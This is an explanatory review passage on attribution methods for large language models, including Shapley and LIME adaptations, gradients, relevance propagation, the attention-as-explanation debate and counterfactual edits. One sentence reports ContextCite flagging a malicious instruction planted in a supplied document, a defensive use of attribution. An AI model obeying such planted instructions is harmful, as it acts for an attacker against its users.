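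Neither method shows the interaction between the words. Separately, the words change the probability by −0.1 and −0.4, but together they raise it by 0.2, which is 0.7 more than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who saw only the scores +0.25 and −0.05 could not know this.

### Scoring a written answer

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an article in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, describes an LLM as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, because the model computes a probability for each possible next token. In the article's example, the model is given the eight-token prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and assigns "No" a probability of about 36% as the next token. LIME or SHAP can score each of the eight prompt tokens for its effect on that probability. Each token in the answer needs its own explanation, so a six-token answer needs 48 scores and a 500-token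 answer would need 4,000.

Most adaptations reduce the whole answer to one number instead. When the model's probabilities are available, researchers can hold the original answer fixed and measure how likely it remains as parts of the prompt disappear. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability per token:

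S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the altered prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. For an answer of one token, this is the log-probability of a class, as in ordinary classification.

Some companies do not release these probabilities for their models. Mindful Modeler gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples. In that case, the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and the researcher scores how similar it is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the answers by their word counts, with less weight on common words (TF-IDF). This can miss a change of meaning. For example, "The loan should be approved" and "The loan should not be approved" share almost all their words.

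Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared log-probability with several similarity measures that use neural networks to compare meaning. Explanations based on log-probability performed well most consistently across different tests, so they recommend it where it is available. Where it is not, the closest substitute in the tests was BERTScore, which compares the two answers through BERT's internal vectors. But in a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared the explanations and thought the BERTScore version was more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that the survey measured only how faithful the explanations seemed.

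*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for open-ended text. The formula works with any score, so additivity holds for log-probability or similarity. But the formula only divides up that score, so if the score measures the answer poorly, the explanations will be poor even though they still add up exactly.

Shapley values may not even add up to the right total when a model's answers are random. Chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that this can break additivity, because each subset's score is used in the calculation for several words and can change between runs. Suppose that "not" alone scores 0.40 when the software calculates the value for "not", but 0.44 when it runs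 the model again for "bad". The values become +0.25 and −0.07, which sum to 0.18 instead of 0.2. Naudot and colleagues restore the total by storing each subset's first result and reusing it. The stored result is still a single random draw, so the scores add up but are no more accurate. Scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability avoids the problem because the model does not generate a new answer.

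### Larger units and fewer calls

A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and each further token doubles the number. TokenSHAP therefore tests only the subsets that lack exactly one token, plus a random sample of the others. It scores a token by the average similarity of the answers when the token is present, minus the average when it is absent. Despite the method's name, this difference is not the Shapley formula. The two give the same scores for two words, as in the equally weighted fit for "not bad", but with more words they generally differ, and TokenSHAP's scores need not sum to the right total.

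To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 which words mattered, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so 0.017 suggests a lot of noise in the test, which makes TokenSHAP's lead less impressive. They also found that adding random subsets improved the estimates only when the sample covered at least about 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, that is more than 400,000 calls to the model.

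A more practical way to reduce the computation is to score larger pieces of text. MExGen, a system by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also limits the number of model calls to a multiple of the number of pieces. Its version of LIME (C-LIME) might use ten altered prompts per piece and deletes only a few pieces at a time. Its version of SHAP (L-SHAP) considers only combinations of neighbouring pieces.

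They tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output score moved. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the method found more influential text. The comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the standard text method in the SHAP software, and with leave-one-out, which deletes each piece once on its own:

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
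|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in all five rows, but three of the margins were small. Leave-one-out also beat PartitionSHAP in three rows, which suggests that much of the gain came from dividing the text into sensible units rather than from the more elaborate scoring. The models tested are older and smaller than current chat models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses the system, applying it with L-SHAP to three open models of seven or eight billion parameters.

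*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of calls much further for questions about a supplied document. The method deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability p of the original answer and fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)). Unlike LIME, it gives every altered document the same weight. The researchers found that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so they use Lasso to set most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

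The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The comparison measured how much the answer's probability fell after the top sentences were removed, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. ContextCite also worked as a security check, ranking a malicious instruction planted in the document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

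High scores identify the sentences that led to the statement, whether or not they support it. If the model made a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. No sentence should score highly if the model relied instead on something it learned in training.

Larger units can make sampling unnecessary because they leave fewer subsets to test. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a few items of price information in a prompt as the players and calculates how much each one, such as the energy price, moved the model's response. Five such items would have only 32 subsets. A document of 15 to 24 sentences has between 33,000 and 17 million subsets of sentences, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) limits its version of LIME to 1,000 altered prompts.

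### Words that work together

The methods so far give each piece a single score, so they don't show how words combine to produce a meaning, as in "not bad". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which hides that the two words produce the positive meaning together.

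SPEX scores groups of words as well as single words. It uses a Fourier transform for sets to express the model's output as a sum of effects, one for each possible group. For "not bad", the pair has the largest effect in size (0.175), followed by "not" (0.125) and "bad" (0.025). LIME and SHAP leave out the pair's effect.

A prompt with n words has 2ⁿ possible groups of words, so SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few groups matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, and identifies the important groups from how the output changes. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for interactions stopped at around 20. It predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single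 score. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the effects are not sparse and may still need too many calls to the model.

They also used SPEX to examine an error by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. In a variant of the trolley problem, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever that would divert it. The model answered "false" to "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. This is more informative than the SHAP scores, though it comes from a single prompt.

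In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls to explain a 100-word input. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, such as those XGBoost builds, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX trains these trees to imitate the language model on masked inputs, then reads the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for equally accurate explanations, but that figure comes from a small BERT-type classifier and an image-and-text model. In tests that also included two Llama models with eight billion parameters, it predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso fit with one coefficient per word or sentence.

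These comparisons use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scored below zero in the earlier tests. It also does so for "not bad", with an R² of about −0.31 over the four texts, compared with about 0.35 for the equally weighted linear fit. For "not" alone, adding its Shapley value to the starting 0.5 predicts 0.75, but the model's probability is 0.4. Although Shapley values divide up one prediction exactly, they are not necessarily a good guide to what the model would do with other parts of the text missing.

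### What one prompt costs

Take a prompt with a document of 100 sentences, each 20 tokens long, and an answer of 100 tokens. Producing the answer involves about 2,100 tokens. Random deletion removes about half of the document on average, so each call then involves about 1,100 tokens. If a million tokens cost one dollar, the bill for explaining the answer would be roughly this:

| Procedure | Calls | Cost | Basis for the number of calls |
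|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset of tokens | about 10⁶⁰² | Impossible | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Every subset of sentences | about 10³⁰ | Impossible | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| SPEX on sentences | 20,000 | $22 | Butler and colleagues |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 | $5.50 | Timing example in Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Leave-one-out on tokens | 2,000 | $4.20 | One per token |
| ProxySPEX on sentences | 2,000 | $2.20 | A tenth of SPEX |
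| C-LIME on sentences | 1,000 | $2.10 | Ten per sentence, as in Monteiro Paes and colleagues |
| Leave-one-out on sentences | 100 | $0.21 | One per sentence |
| ContextCite | 32 | $0.04 | Example in Cohen-Wang and colleagues |

The answer itself costs about a fifth of a cent. Spending a few dollars on an explanation is affordable for investigating one disputed decision, but not for explaining every reply of a busy chatbot. The procedures also differ in accuracy and in what they measure, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. All these costs apply only when the answer's probability is available. If the model has to write 5,000 new answers, the cost rises, because companies usually charge more for output than for input.

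Using fewer samples makes the estimates less reliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that estimated Shapley values for text classifiers became stable only with more than 2,000 altered inputs, and that longer texts need more. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for long prompts, where a few random orders give weak results and many take a great deal of computation.

Several newer methods reduce computation by using a substitute model that takes less compute to run. In *RoPE-LIME* (2026), a closed model writes the answer once, and a small open model then calculates how probable that answer is for each altered prompt. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a substitute only to find the relevant part of a long prompt, then tests that part on the original model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* trains a model to predict the Shapley values directly, and *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact values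 for a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its predictions on similar stored examples. The scores may describe the substitute rather than the model being explained. Focus-LIME reduces this risk because its final scores still come from the original model, although the substitute could discard an important part of the prompt.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) keeps the original model and uses earlier responses to choose which alteration to test next. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids deletion for search engines that write answers from retrieved sources. An LLM splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports them, and a formula turns the ratings into Shapley values. With GPT-4.1 nano, this method balanced cost and accuracy better than Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out. But the ratings measure support, and a source can support a statement without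 having led the model to make it.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every token's leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output would change if that token were deleted. The number of calls to the model need not grow with the length of the prompt. They gradually reduce the model's attention to a token and use derivatives to predict the effect of deleting it entirely. For an error of about ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. This guarantee depends on a stability condition, which requires the higher-order terms in the model's response to shrink quickly. They prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

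This removes one of the main objections about computation, but only for people with access to the model's internals, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary one. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small LLM. Leave-one-out is also less informative than a Shapley value. For "not bad", it gives the two words +0.6 and +0.3, which add up to 0.9, while the total change is only 0.2.

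### Unnatural inputs

Deleting random words produces text that nobody would write, and the model's output on such text may reveal little about how it processed the original. Placeholders can themselves affect the output. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added extra mask tokens to the inputs of LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked positions. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the basic version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. Adding dots instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. For a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects. Ordinary LLMs write from left to right and do not use masks this way, so these figures do not apply to them.

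Deleting whole sentences partly solves this problem, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical. Limiting how many pieces are deleted at once, as C-LIME does, also helps by keeping the altered prompts close to the original. Neither method helps much when the question is about single words. Researchers can instead replace a word with a realistic alternative, such as another place name, but Mindful Modeler notes that this also changes how to interpret the score.

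Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average the answer's probability over every token that could stand in the position, rather than choosing one substitute. They weight each token by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. The attribution score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the real token to this average. Implausible substitutes get little weight, which answers much of the objection about unnatural text. But the exact average has one term for each token in the vocabulary, which can mean 200,000 terms, and the method needs the model's probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on eight models with only seven prompts.

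The choice of replacement can change the sign of an attribution score. Suppose an LLM has refused a loan applicant with a credit score of 580. If the LLM treats a missing credit score as worse than a low one, deleting the number will make 580 appear to have helped the applicant, while replacing it with 720 will make 580 appear to have hurt the applicant.

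## What do gradients, relevance propagation and attention show?

LIME and SHAP require many outputs from a model but no access to its internals. Gradients, relevance propagation and attention instead use the numbers inside the network, often from a single run. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Relevance propagation works backward through the layers to divide the output score among the inputs. Attention weights record how much each token draws on the others. These methods require the model's weights, so only the owner of a closed model can apply them to it.

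A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model, from prompt to output. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, as in training.

| Method | Access needed | Work to explain one output score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Outputs | Many forward passes |
| Attention weights | Attention values inside the model | One forward pass |
| Gradient × input | Weights, and software that computes gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
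| Integrated gradients | Same as gradient × input | About 20 to 300 of each |
| AttnLRP | Same, with a rule for every type of layer | One forward and one backward pass |

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. For text, researchers compute the gradient for each token's vector. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, give two common ways to turn it into a single score:

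‖∂p/∂xₙ‖ or (∂p/∂xₙ) · xₙ

where p is the probability of the output and xₙ is the vector of token n. The length of the gradient, on the left, shows only how sensitive the output is to the token. Gradient × input, on the right, can be negative, so it can show that a token counted against the output.

Both scores can miss a feature that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

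f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. A credit model that stopped rewarding income above $50,000 would behave the same way. An applicant earning $100,000 might owe the approval to that income, but it would score zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

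IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

The phrase "not bad" shows how these methods relate to deletion and Shapley values. Suppose each word can be partly present, with a for "not" and b for "bad" running from 0 to 1, and the probability of "positive" is

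0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.7ab

This matches the four probabilities used earlier for the phrase. For the full phrase, gradient × input gives +0.6 for "not" and +0.3 for "bad", the same scores as deleting each word in turn. Integrated gradients gives +0.25 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not match for every function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

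For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients. Points between that vector and the vector for a word such as "bad" do not correspond to any word, so the method relies on inputs the model was not trained on. Plain gradients avoid this problem because they use only the real input.

Explaining each token of a generated answer separately with gradient × input takes one backward pass per token, according to Wu and colleagues. With integrated gradients at 50 points, a 100-token answer would take 5,000 backward passes. Taking the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability instead avoids most of these passes.

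### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this down to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains the governing principle as conservation: in every layer, the neurons' shares should sum to the output score. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the basic rule is

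Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the total that neuron j receives. Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes relevances of +3 and −1 back to them.

Transformers also contain attention and normalisation steps, which are not weighted sums with fixed weights. Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these steps as the main reasons that plain gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. Its method treats the attention weights and rescaling factors as constants, which makes the scores more stable but gives a token no credit for changing where the model attends.

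Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for these steps. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half the relevance. Normalisation layers pass relevance back unchanged. For softmax, which turns scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where R′ is the relevance arriving from the layer above. Softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so a constant term absorbs some of the relevance, and the input scores need not sum exactly to the output. In software, the whole procedure amounts to gradient × input with a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes, which is why one backward pass is enough.

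To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the highest-scored tokens first and tracked the model's confidence, then did the same starting with the lowest-scored tokens. The faithfulness score is the area between the two confidence curves, so random token scores should give about zero. To measure plausibility, they used SQuAD, a set of questions with supplied passages, and checked how often the top-scored token lay within the answer that people had marked.

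| Method | Faithfulness, LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Faithfulness, LLaMA 2-7B, next word in Wikipedia | Top token in marked answer, Mixtral 8x7B | Top token in marked answer, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention combined across layers | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
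| The same, weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score on both tasks, and gradient × input was barely better than chance. Achtibat and colleagues attribute gradient × input's low score to noise, since gradients in deep networks fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs. They did not run Kernel SHAP on the language models because it requires too much computation, so these results do not show whether AttnLRP is more faithful than SHAP.

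The backward pass also scores every neuron. The small model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responds strongly to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that changing the two neurons together can change the answer, but amplifying a neuron so strongly can force an output that has little to do with the neuron's normal role.

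Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a more basic objection to LRP in 2017. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different LRP scores, because the rules depend on how each network is built. This is a serious flaw if the scores are meant to explain the model's behaviour, but it matters less if they are meant to show how one particular network computed its answer.

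LRP is also harder to apply because its rules depend on the network's design. Wu and colleagues point out that even LLaMA and GPT models need different rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the basic operations that the software records during the forward pass, so researchers don't have to write a new version of LRP for each model. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that earlier versions lost some of the relevance because they ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order.

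### The dispute over attention

An attention weight measures how heavily one step in the model drew on a position. The weights are positive and sum to one for each token, so they are easy to mistake for a list of what mattered to the answer, but a position's effect on the answer also depends on the rest of the network. BertViz, a viewer that Cambria and colleagues describe, displays the weights for individual parts of a model or for all its layers at once.

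Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the usual assumption that attention weights show how important each word is. They used recurrent networks, which process words in order and were common before transformers, and reasoned that the weights should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the weights' average rank correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.67. The difference makes sense because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, so the weight on a position reflects more than one word.

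Jain and Wallace also tried changing the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attended mostly to "waste". They found very different weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction, a 0.01 score for "positive". Shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by 0.006. They argued that highlighting "waste" as the reason is misleading if the model would have reached the same answer while attending to "was".

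Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

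They first tested whether the models needed attention by forcing equal weights on every word. This barely affected news classification, where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. On such a task, getting the same answer after changing the attention weights proves little. F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706, when the task was to identify diabetes from hospital records, so attention mattered more there. When they retrained the models from different random starting points, the attention weights for some diabetes records varied widely, even without any attempt to manipulate them.

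Next, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. They succeeded, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had inserted by hand. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they supplied each set of weights to a simple model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model's F1 was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. The original attention therefore contained useful information about which words matter.

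Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation. They thereby concede much of Jain and Wallace's case. A model can learn different attention weights and make nearly the same predictions, so the weights alone do not identify what drove a prediction.

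Later work gives clearer guidance on how to use attention than on whether it counts as an explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites experiments by Serrano and Smith in which multiplying attention by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar pattern with LLaMA, where attention combined across layers did worse than random scores but became one of the better methods when weighted by gradients. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a 2022 review that concluded that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

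### Software and worked examples in prompts

Researchers rarely program these methods from scratch. Captum provides standard versions for models built in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Inseq, released in 2023, is designed for models that write text. Cambria and colleagues describe it as a single interface to many attribution methods that shows the scores as heatmaps. Such packages make results easier to reproduce, but they don't cover every model. When Shilpika and colleagues used Inseq in 2026, it did not support the OLMo models, and one of its methods did not run on Llama on their system.

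In another 2023 study covered by Cambria and colleagues, Li and colleagues used saliency maps to examine how examples in a prompt affect predictions. A prompt might contain several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one for the model to label. Li and colleagues swapped the labels, changed the examples' text or added explanations, and compared the maps. A map can show whether the prediction is more sensitive to an example's text or to its label, which can't be seen from the final answer alone. *Towards Transparent AI* lists a saliency analysis of this kind on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are far smaller than current chat models.

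### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. *Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement between them, especially on a transformer, and argues that rank correlation between methods is a poor measure of their quality. That argument weakens the part of Jain and Wallace's case that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted, because when attention and gradients disagree, the gradients could be wrong. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a similar disagreement for relevance propagation.

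Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and attention on five models. They call these LLMs, but all five are classifiers of BERT's type, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge. The models classified the sentiment of 50,000 film reviews and 31,016 tweets. The results for the largest model on film reviews were:

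| Method | Agreement with people | Change after small edits (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrast between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.441 | 0.963 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.9999 | 0.04 |

To measure agreement with people, three machine-learning experts marked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. LIME's score of 0.97 means it ranked those words highly. Such agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness. LIME's agreement was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, while LRP's fell from 0.64 for the smallest to 0.20 for the largest. Bigger models might use evidence that people overlook, or basic LRP might work badly on them. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

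The other columns also need careful reading. Consistency measures whether copies of a model with similar attention also get similar explanations, so attention gets a near-perfect score because of how the test is defined. The test of small edits subtracts raw scores, which favours methods whose scores are small. In a review of 179 words, the average length in this dataset, the average attention weight is about 0.006, so a change of 0.007 could be relatively large. Contrast measures how differently a method scores words for the positive and negative classes, so a method could do well by exaggerating the difference.

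Mersha and colleagues also combine the four measures into an overall score, and LIME scores highest. They report the same score for integrated gradients and SHAP on this model, 0.74, but averaging the four results with their formula gives integrated gradients only 0.57. LIME still leads after this correction. None of the four measures tests whether the highlighted words drove the prediction, so LIME's lead does not show that it is the most faithful method. The LRP results come from the basic rule rather than AttnLRP.

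### Tests on models that write text

Shilpika and colleagues compared their probability-based score with five other methods on six generative models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The five were gradient × input, LIME, occlusion (masking each token in turn), a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. Unlike Mersha and colleagues, they focused on faithfulness, measuring how far the answer's probability fell after replacing the highest-scoring tokens, how much of that probability remained with only those tokens, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random changes.

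Their method did best or came close in most cases. The evidence is thin because the tests used few prompts and no model with more than 1.7 billion parameters. The tests may also favour the method, because it averages over possible replacements for a token and some of the tests replace tokens too. Unlike the alternatives, the method has no settings for the user to choose, but it is slower.

One prompt tested by Shilpika and colleagues shows how an attribution score can lead to a useful check. The prompt gave a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B gave the right year, 1997, but surrounded it with stray punctuation and a remark about grammar. The model reads "Passage" as two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score, meaning that the muddled answer was more likely when other tokens replaced it. When they changed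 the label to "Sentence", the model replied more clearly: "The answer is 1997." They suggest that the original format was rare in the training data, but the experiment confirms only that the label affected the answer.

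## What can counterfactual explanations show?

Replacing the label "Passage" with "Sentence" in the Cassini prompt changed the model's answer, which is direct evidence that the label mattered. A counterfactual explanation is an edit of this kind, specifically the smallest acceptable change to an input that changes the output. Counterfactuals made up only a small share of the papers that Calderon and Reichart counted, but anyone who can run the model can check them, which is an advantage over explanations in words.

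### The smallest edit

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, state the objective as

x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f is the model, x is the original input and d is a measure of distance, such as the number of words changed. The formula leaves out what makes an edit acceptable. For text, researchers usually want something grammatical that a person might have written.

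The model in the earlier example gave "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. If it labels anything above 0.5 as positive, deleting either word changes the label. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.1, and deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.4. The two edits are equally small, so there is no single smallest edit, though "bad" is a more natural review than "not". Deleting "bad" makes the label negative even though the word's Shapley value, −0.05, counted slightly against a positive label.

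Kalyvas and colleagues give a longer example, in which "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The model labels the edited version positive. The edit replaces four of the eleven words and deletes three. A second version replaces only three words, turning "dull" into "engaging", "predictable" into "enjoyable" and "failed" into "managed". It is the better counterfactual because it also changes the label, with fewer edits, but changing "failed" alone might have been enough.

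Researchers call a counterfactual valid if the edited text changes the model's output as intended, and minimal if no smaller edit would work. They can check validity by running the model once more, but minimality is much harder to establish because there are too many possible edits to test. Most studies therefore only measure how much of the original text remains.

### Changing words and changing concepts

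An edit that changes the label may alter several things about a text at once. To learn whether one property matters, such as a review's tone, researchers have to change the tone while keeping the facts, which can mean rewriting most of the words. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of changing only the service from bad to good in the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The correct edit is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" is wrong because it drops the mention of decor and leaves the service bad.

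The effect of the concept on the model's output for one text is f(x̃) − f(x), where x is the original text and x̃ is the edited version. The edit doesn't have to change the predicted label. For a model that predicts one to five stars, the effect is a list of five changes in probability. Averaging these changes over many reviews gives a global explanation. The paired loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion were a test of this kind.

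### Writing fluent edits

A researcher can raise an applicant's income by a dollar at a time, but there is no series of small steps from "rude" to "friendly". Swapping words mechanically often produces nonsense. People write better edits, but *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of four to five minutes per edit. People also overlook some possible edits. For "It is great for kids", they may think of "not great" but miss "great for no one".

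Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can ask for a type of change, such as a negation or an insertion, and mark where it should go. A filter discards edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than to the original. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the results, depending on the dataset, were likely to be by native speakers.

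Polyjuice generates its edits without using the model under study. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these edits become an explanation only when researchers run that model on them and select the ones that change its prediction most. In the later work with LLMs, too, the LLM supplies test inputs, and the evidence comes from the tested model's responses.

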